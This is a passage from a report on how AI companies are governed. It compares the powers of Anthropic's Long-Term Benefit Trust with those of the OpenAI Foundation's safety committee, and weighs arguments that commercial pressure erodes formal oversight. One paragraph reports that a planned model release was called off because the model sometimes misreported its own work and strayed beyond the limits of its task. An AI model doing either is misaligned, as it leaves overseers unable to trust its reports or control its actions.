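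### What the trustees are entitled to know

The Trust can't choose directors well if it doesn't know what the company is doing. Class T stock therefore came with what Anthropic called "protective provisions" and described as a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In venture capital deals, that term usually means an investor's right to veto certain actions, not just to be notified of them.

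In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter in force shortly before the listing. The charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or a change in ownership of a majority of the company's shares. The writer presumed that the notice was meant to let the Trust act through its directors to prevent a step it disliked.

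That reading may also resolve a disagreement about how much the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's October registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the Trust blocks decisions only through the directors it elects.

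The trustees also have a separate agreement with the company that, according to Morley and colleagues, gives them broad power to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work whose cost is clearly out of proportion to its value.

This goes well beyond what ICANN's groups can ask for. Those groups can inspect accounting records and board minutes, while Anthropic's trustees could presumably ask for the results of a model's safety tests. But the trustees would have to know enough to ask, and the company could argue that some requests fall under the exceptions.

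Outsiders know less about the trustees' own obligations. The charter that loops examined referred to a "voting agreement" that Anthropic had not then published, and loops suggested the agreement might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. There is no sign that it did. But because the Trust's value lies in its independence, it has good reason to publish any contract that concerns its votes.

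### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic adopted a new charter for its November 2026 listing. The Trust kept its four board seats, and the founders gained a majority of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other three directors.

| Class of stock | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
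| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, from a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

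Even if every Class A share voted against one of the founders' candidates, the candidate would still win by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares when the offering closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026), but their votes can't decide any director's election while the founders agree.

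Most of the founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and the public's preferences then decide the general vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds it.

After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors themselves. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor couldn't replace all the ordinary directors in one year. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

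Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share might support the Trust, because a mission lock is safer if investors seeking higher profits can't win the general vote, and founders who care about safety may elect directors who sympathise with the trustees.

But the founders also run the company and own much of it. Lichtenberg put their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although they have pledged to give most of that away. The founders' three directors are likely to include some of the executives involved in any disagreement with the trustees. Before the listing, two of the seven directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

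The non-voting Class N stock deals with a different group of insiders, the companies that sell computing power to Anthropic. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, not counting a small dilution from extra shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

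If these shares had votes, suppliers could support directors who favoured buying more chips. Their contracts still give them influence over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. As Zinner notes, having those rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but its vote then counts only within the 49.9 percent.

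The Trust's power over the board exists to provide independence, but it also exempts Anthropic from one of Nasdaq's independence requirements. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee, which receives notice of new trustees.

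### The designated director

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, one of the Trust's four seats is an exception because it carries "an additional approval requirement".

The approval appears to come from employees. The board's Nominating and Governance Committee seems able to put the Trust's choice for this seat, the "designated" director, to a vote of the employees who hold Class E stock. The committee can also do this if the trustees want to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without showing misconduct or a similar failing. Important details are less clear, especially what happens to the seat if the employees vote no.

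There is a reasonable argument for such a rule. Stockholders can't vote the trustees out in the ordinary way, and four people who meet from time to time could misjudge a company with thousands of staff. Employees see how the company works from the inside. The founders receive no Class E stock, so they can't cast these votes.

Although the rule covers only one seat, it would leave the Trust in free control of three of the seven, the same number the founders control through Class F. The designated director would then hold the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagreed. The trustees would still nominate that director, so neither the founders nor the employees could install their own candidate. But they might be able to block someone the trustees wanted, or retain someone the trustees wanted to dismiss.

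Employees might well side with the trustees on a question of safety, though many would have a reason not to because they own shares. The committee that decides whether to call the vote includes Anthropic's president, so the company could choose to involve employees when it expected their support. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and on this reading the vote on the designated seat is one way they could frustrate it.

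### A worked example: stopping a model's release

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a new model in a week, and the trustees come to believe that its safeguards are too weak.

The trustees first have to find out about the problem. Their right to notice might not help, because the charter before the listing required notice when Anthropic transferred a capable model. Selling access over the internet may not count as a transfer, since the model stays on computers the company controls. The trustees could use their information agreement to request the test results. They might also hear from the board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold Trust seats.

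The trustees have no votes on the board, but they can explain their concerns to the directors. PBC law would protect the directors whichever way they decided, as long as they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

Executives normally decide when to release a model, so a director who agrees with the trustees needs the board to intervene to stop a release. We assume that the Trust's directors want to stop the release, unless the table shows otherwise, and that the three directors elected by the general vote, including Dario Amodei, want it to proceed.

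| Directors voting | For stopping | For releasing | If the board votes on stopping the release | If the board votes on approving the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, with the Trust's four united | 4 | 3 | Release stopped | Release refused |
| All seven, with one Trust director in favour of release | 3 | 4 | Release proceeds | Release approved |
| Six, with one Trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Tie | Tie |
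| Six, with one Trust seat vacant and one other director won over | 4 | 2 | Release stopped | Release refused |

When every seat is filled, the directors chosen by the trustees have a majority of four to three. If one of the four disagrees, the others need a vote from the other side to win. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, they no longer have a majority.

Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. It is unclear whether the new charter keeps that rule. If it does not, Delaware's default rule applies, and a motion needs the support of a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails.

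Whether Amodei has a casting vote makes no difference to a motion to stop the release. He would use the vote to defeat the motion, and without it the tied motion would fail anyway, so the executives could go ahead. The casting vote matters if the board has to approve the release first, because Amodei could then use it to approve the model, whereas a tie without it would block the release.

So when a Trust seat is vacant, whether three Trust directors can stop a release depends largely on whether it needs the board's approval or can go ahead unless the board objects. They could hold back a model on their own if the board had to approve every major release and the chief executive had no casting vote, but not if executives can release models without asking.

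The trustees could respond to a tie by filling the empty seat. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it doesn't need to campaign for votes. The appointment could be quick if the trustees already had a willing candidate, but finding one may take much longer than the week in this example. The seat that was empty in early October had been vacant since May.

If the obstacle is a Trust director who disagrees, the trustees could remove that director and elect another, and for three of the four seats they could do this themselves. They couldn't make the new director promise to vote against the release, since a director must decide on the evidence after taking office. They would have to choose someone whose judgment they trusted and give that person time to study the test results.

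Filling or changing the designated seat could take longer. If that seat were vacant, the nominating committee could apparently put the new appointment to an employee vote, and the board would remain tied during the vote. If the director in that seat favoured release, the committee could ask employees to vote on whether the trustees could remove that director. In either case, the company could start selling the model before the votes were counted.

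Suppose instead that the trustees get their fourth vote in time and the board orders the release to stop. Amodei would have to comply. If he refused, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, because the board chooses who holds that job. The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote would give them no say in that decision.

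## The case for control by a nonprofit parent: the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic's trustees can stop a release only through the directors they elect. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and one of its committees can halt a release directly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made both powers conditions of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

### Why a charity, and why public officials

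OpenAI needs a lot of capital, and investors expect shares in return. If those shares carried the usual right to elect directors, every sale would shift control towards people who want a profit. Instead, the Foundation appoints the board no matter how many ordinary shares the company sells. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents this as a way to raise money and attract staff while a nonprofit with the same mission stays in control.

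The attorneys general had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since an attorney general can question a neglectful board on behalf of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

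That authority extends to the business only through the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who had campaigned for nonprofit control, points out that attorneys general are the main regulators of charities, not of public benefit corporations (PBCs). If the charity had given up control of the company, the attorneys general would have lost most of their ability to monitor the company.

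Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come before its financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair deal in money and access to technology. She hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes in this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

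The best argument for OpenAI's arrangement is probably that the company had to negotiate it with officials who could have opposed its plan, whereas Anthropic wrote the terms of its Trust itself. The nonprofit came out of those negotiations with more power than OpenAI had first offered it.

### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. The nonprofit managed the business and capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their money, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The nonprofit had a right to all profits above the caps. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive.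 It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business without the nonprofit's control and that the nonprofit do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Jennings had opened her review two months earlier, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Microsoft provisionally accepted new financial terms in September, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

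The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and has an approval right on safety and security |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | On no decision | On safety and security decisions |
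| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The outcome looks better than the 2024 proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. Not For Private Gain considered it a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group particularly regretted that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, because OpenAI had created the business to pay for developing AGI safely.

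### Who owns the company

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The first two shares have probably shrunk since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all that money bought new shares, the older shares now make up about 86 percent of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake would then be 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. Microsoft's would be about 23 percent if it bought none of the new shares. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) still gave the Foundation's stake as 26 percent in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

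OpenAI was still preparing for a stock market listing in September 2026, so a listing hasn't yet changed the shares. The company filed confidential papers in June but said a listing "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief told employees to expect one in 2027 or sooner. A listing that raised new money would dilute the Foundation's financial stake again. It need not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because that power comes from a special class of stock, whatever the size of the stake.

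The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that level. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant would make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could influence decisions about releasing models. The long deadline weakens that concern a little, because a model that caused a disaster before then could make the warrant worthless.

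### What the restructuring agreements require

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which Bonta agreed not to object. Delaware's counterpart, the Statement of No Objection, contains nearly all the same commitments. One difference is that only California requires notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of the state.

The Foundation has the "sole power" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds the company's Class N stock. The Foundation's board decides whether to ever give up that stock. (It is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock, which has almost no votes.)

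The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call this power "sole". According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on the nine-member board of September 2026.

Shareholders would find this hard against the Foundation's wishes. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation still has 26 percent, the others would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds of the total, which they couldn't do without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. But the Foundation's protection weakens as its stake shrinks, and a director who annoys the largest investors has some reason to worry about them.

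**Changes to the company.** OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock
- make charter or bylaw changes that particularly harm the Foundation's rights as the holder of Class N.

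Like the powers of ICANN's Empowered Community, these powers are limited to a specific list, but one board can use them without persuading four separate groups. The powers protect the structure and don't cover ordinary business such as budgets or prices.

The agreements replace the usual PBC balancing test with a stricter rule on safety and security. On those questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The company's charter contains this rule, as Delaware law allows.

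Suppose delaying a model would cost $2 billion in sales. Anthropic's directors may weigh that loss against the danger to the public, while OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the loss to stockholders. They could still argue that the money matters to the mission, because a poorer OpenAI would have less influence over how AGI develops. Anthropic's founders believe something similar about their own company, and no rule about whose interests count can stop directors from reasoning this way.

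The rule's reach is also uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a charter amendment that materially reduces its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

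The 21-day notice rule gives the officials time to object but not a vote, and what they could do in court is a separate question. The rule also doesn't cover the release of a model, however dangerous.

The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but argued that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate does not include it.

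### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee consists of Foundation directors. It existed before the restructuring, and in September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to Peters's Verge report on the change, the chair was then Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

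The attorneys general insisted that the committee stay with the nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore act when it decides that the rules missed something, without having to prove that anyone broke them.

The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the company must wait for the committee's approval, or that it can proceed unless the committee objects. If members are too busy, divided or short of information to decide, a release would be blocked under the first reading but not the second. OpenAI had to give the contract to the California attorney general, but it has not published the contract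 or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

Kolter can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about AI safety and security, so he depends on what executives choose to tell the board. But the Foundation can also ask the company for staff and for access to research and models, free of charge. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the Foundation's board decides.

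Anthropic's trustees have no such final say over what they receive. But the usefulness of the Foundation's right depends on the people available to exercise it, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, describes how the company assesses the most severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to those risks, although critics dispute how closely the company has followed it. A major release goes through roughly these steps:

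1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which is internal to the company, decides whether the model has reached a risk threshold. "High" means that it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open a new one. The group can ask for deeper tests, including work by outside experts.
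3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff describe their precautions in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient.
4. OpenAI's leadership makes the company's decision. Stokel-Walker identifies the person responsible as the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates.
5. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision and can require changes or halt the release.

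The position of the fifth step isn't entirely clear. In 2024 OpenAI said that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. In court testimony in May 2026, Kolter spoke of asking for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that the committee normally looks at important models before they are released.

The internal group has less independence than the committee. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the group's leaders rotate on one-year terms. The framework asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The company can also change, at its discretion, who supplies the group's evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic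 risks, and gave the work to other teams.

The framework also doesn't cover every way a model can be unsafe. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model sometimes misreported its own work and did not stay within the limits of its task well enough. The framework tracks three dangers, and neither fault is among them. The company itself decided to stop this release, but if executives had wanted to go ahead, the committee could have objected without citing a threshold.

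### Who has to act

| Who | What they can do about a release | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend against it | The leadership must accept the advice |
| Altman or his designate | Hold the model back | One person's decision |
| OpenAI Group's board | Overrule the executives | A majority of directors, considering only the mission |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt the release | A decision by the committee, whose voting rule isn't public |
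| The Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors | Six of eleven votes, if a simple majority is enough |
| The attorneys general | Question the Foundation's directors or go to court | No power in the agreements to order a halt themselves |

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing a model and Altman agrees, but Kolter thinks the safeguards are too weak. He needs only his committee, not the company's board, to take his side.

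Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. If the four members from 2024 are still on it, the committee now has five members, and three votes would make a majority. Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so they would need the vote of one member who is also a director of the company. Before Christiano joined, Kolter would have needed two such votes.

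The company would then have to stop, whereas Anthropic's trustees would still have to win over four directors.

If OpenAI's executives ignored the committee and the company's board supported them, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract or replace the directors. Replacing them would take six votes on the Foundation's eleven-member board. Nine of its members are also company directors, so Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of the nine to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. The committee needs one company director's support to order a halt, but the Foundation would need four to use its strongest means of enforcing the order.

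### The same people on both boards

The main objection to this arrangement is that the two boards share those nine directors. A parent can supervise a company only if the parent's directors are willing to disagree with the company, and here most of them also sit on the company's board. Altman, the chief executive, is on both boards, so he helps govern the charity that oversees him.

Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless" and might even protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk.

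Money makes the problem worse. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Before Christiano joined, six of the ten Foundation directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer.

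The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers are the only people who automatically do not qualify, but the board itself decides which outside interests compromise a director's judgment.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its business in detail, and a separate board of part-time philanthropists might notice less.

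The rule on safety and security also removes one legal conflict. The Foundation's directors must serve the mission, and those who also sit on the company's board may consider only the mission on safety questions, so their two duties match when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The duties can still diverge on a merger or a new class of stock, where the Foundation's approval is supposed to protect it from the company. The memorandum requires shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, which can help them recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

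The more substantial reply is to appoint Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to be such a director, and Kolter has been chair since the restructuring. It also required a second such director within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

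Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

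A committee with Kolter and Christiano on it seems very unlikely to approve decisions automatically. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's Trust lacks AI safety expertise would not apply to it.

Christiano's appointment doesn't quite match the California text, which calls for "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this seems to require moving an existing director off the company's board. Delaware's announcement mentions only two directors who don't serve on both boards, and Christiano clearly fits that description. The proportion of shared directors is almost the same either way, at nine of eleven with his appointment and eight of ten if an existing director had moved. An outsider with no history on the company's board is probably the better choice for independence, but the nine shared directors can still outvote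 him and Kolter in any vote of the full Foundation board.

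## The case that formal powers yield to commercial pressure

Sceptics argue that a company can give an outside body strong legal powers and still do what its investors, staff and suppliers want. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, made this case in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and then took him back. He wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

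He still sees some use for such structures, and Board Agenda quotes him as saying that good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase". But he argued that if AI became uncontrollable, a safety-minded board would be too late to shut it down, so governments would have to regulate catastrophic risks themselves.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, extends the argument with a concept from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the main danger is a takeover. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to abandon the company's social commitments offers $110. Someone with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and their decision will almost certainly not determine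 whether the bid succeeds. Even shareholders who dislike the plan may therefore sell. Directors who foresee such a takeover abandon the commitments themselves, to raise profits and keep bidders away.

Anthropic and OpenAI have largely protected themselves against takeovers. A bidder can't take control of Anthropic's board by buying its public shares, and nobody can buy OpenAI without the Foundation's approval. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because the companies can easily replace ordinary shareholders but can't easily do without their engineers or the firms that supply their computing power.

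Sceptics point to four pressures. Investors and suppliers can withhold what the company needs, and employees who own shares can side with management. Overseers may depend on the people they oversee, or come to share the company's point of view.

### Investors and suppliers can withhold what the company needs

Investors without votes can still tell a board that they won't buy the next issue of shares if the company delays a product, because no charter can oblige them to invest. Tallarita's doubts about OpenAI rested on its need for very large amounts of cash. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite a related point by the legal scholar Gad Weiss that venture investors often invest in stages, which gives them several chances to press a company to make safety less of a priority.

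Suppliers can have even more influence. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of computing credits, so the same company supplied both funding and computing power.

Commercial pressure varies over time. Anthropic's listing left it with plenty of cash, so investors can't threaten it with immediate collapse. This is a better time than most for a trustee who wants to hold back a model. But Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed its cash. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will need investors again, and directors who expect this may avoid upsetting them now.

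### Employees who own shares can side with management

Employees who receive only a salary usually want a stable employer and have some reason to dislike a risky product launch, but those who also hold shares gain if the risk pays off. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes "superstakeholders" because they combine a shareholder's interest in profit with the ability to cripple the company by leaving.

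Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024, so its employees' shares nearly tripled in value. Between those two dates, the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he soon returned.

The chapter acknowledges that its account of the employees' motives is speculative. Some may have trusted Altman or thought the board had treated him badly. But the board faced the same threat whatever their reasons, and the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will follow him to a competitor.

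One possible remedy is to pay employees partly according to the company's safety record. Companies already grant shares whose number depends on performance, usually over three years. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from its mission may measure it generously. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's Trust could judge safety better. A harder problem is that some dangers may appear long after the three years, and few employees would wait decades for their pay.

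Anthropic's listing may reduce the pressure a little. Employees who can sell their shares on the open market don't need to keep most of their wealth in the company. But those who keep their shares can now see how much a product delay costs them on the day the company announces it.

### Overseers can depend on the people they oversee

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control illusory when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. He compared it to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests, and he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try to when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which on balance supports Weissman's argument.

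Overseers may also depend on others to keep their powers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that large enough majorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. He argued that this could restrain the trustees even if the stockholders never held a vote. A trustee who expects to lose a power by using it has a good reason not to use it. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement at the time, and he objected mainly to the secrecy. He did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

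Dependence on information is harder to see. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of it in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever knows most about the options. A superior who hasn't studied the options may do better to accept a subordinate's recommendation than to make an uninformed choice, even if the subordinate has somewhat different aims.

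A hypothetical safety committee can stop any of the ten models a company plans to release in a year. It has time to investigate only two properly, so it picks two at random and approves the other eight on the executives' recommendation. The executives want to release all ten. If the committee knew everything the executives knew, it would stop two.

On average, this committee lets 1.6 of the two dangerous models through. It has formal authority over ten releases but real authority over only two. More generally, if there are *n* releases, the committee investigates a share *E* of them, and the two sides would agree on a share *a*, the expected number of mistakes is:

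*n* × (1 − *E*) × (1 − *a*)

Here that is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the committee had enough staff to investigate four releases, the figure would fall to 1.2. Choosing executives who more often agree with the committee would also reduce it.

The committee could instead refuse to approve any model it hasn't investigated. Of the eight it didn't investigate, an average of 6.4 are safe and 1.6 are dangerous. Blocking all eight is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as delaying a safe one, as a catastrophe easily would.

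So overseers give way because they are reluctant to hold back products that are probably safe, and that reluctance is likely to grow with the money at stake. A lack of information doesn't by itself force them to do so.

Aghion and Tirole argued that superiors can do better by not examining everything. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good ideas, so leaving them real authority can benefit both sides.

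Closer oversight can also reduce the information that overseers receive. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model a chief executive who shares information with directors partly to get their advice, and who shares less if he can get advice privately from an AI system. Companies in the model respond by making their boards less independent, which leads him to share more but weakens their monitoring of him. OpenAI's defence of its shared directors relies on a similar trade-off. The Trust and the Foundation can both demand information from outside, which might avoid the trade-off if they have people who know what to ask for.

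### Overseers can share the company's outlook

Trustees who own no shares, do not fear removal and have full access to the test results could still fail to object if they agree with the executives. Kreps told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity".

She also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their safeguards as they face more competition, including from Chinese models that answer almost any question. Executives could defend such a change with the familiar argument that a company needs commercial success to influence safety, and trustees who accepted it would see no reason to object.

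The other pressures tend to leave traces, such as a cancelled investment or a letter threatening mass resignation, but agreement leaves very few. Outsiders find it hard to tell a board that was persuaded by the evidence from one that has stopped asking questions. The obvious remedy is to appoint people who have publicly disagreed with the company, as the Foundation did with Christiano, but they need enough votes to affect decisions.

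### Ben & Jerry's: listed powers against a determined owner

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors whose interests clearly conflicted with it. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000.

To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board with eleven seats. It filled two of them. The nine other directors chose their own successors, and a director from that group could lose the seat only if a majority of the group asked for it. The board had only the powers that the agreements listed:

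- It had primary responsibility for the company's social mission, including eleven priorities such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in dairy farming.
- It protected the brand, and could block a licence or other use of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged to be inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity".
- It divided the company's charitable contributions between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes.

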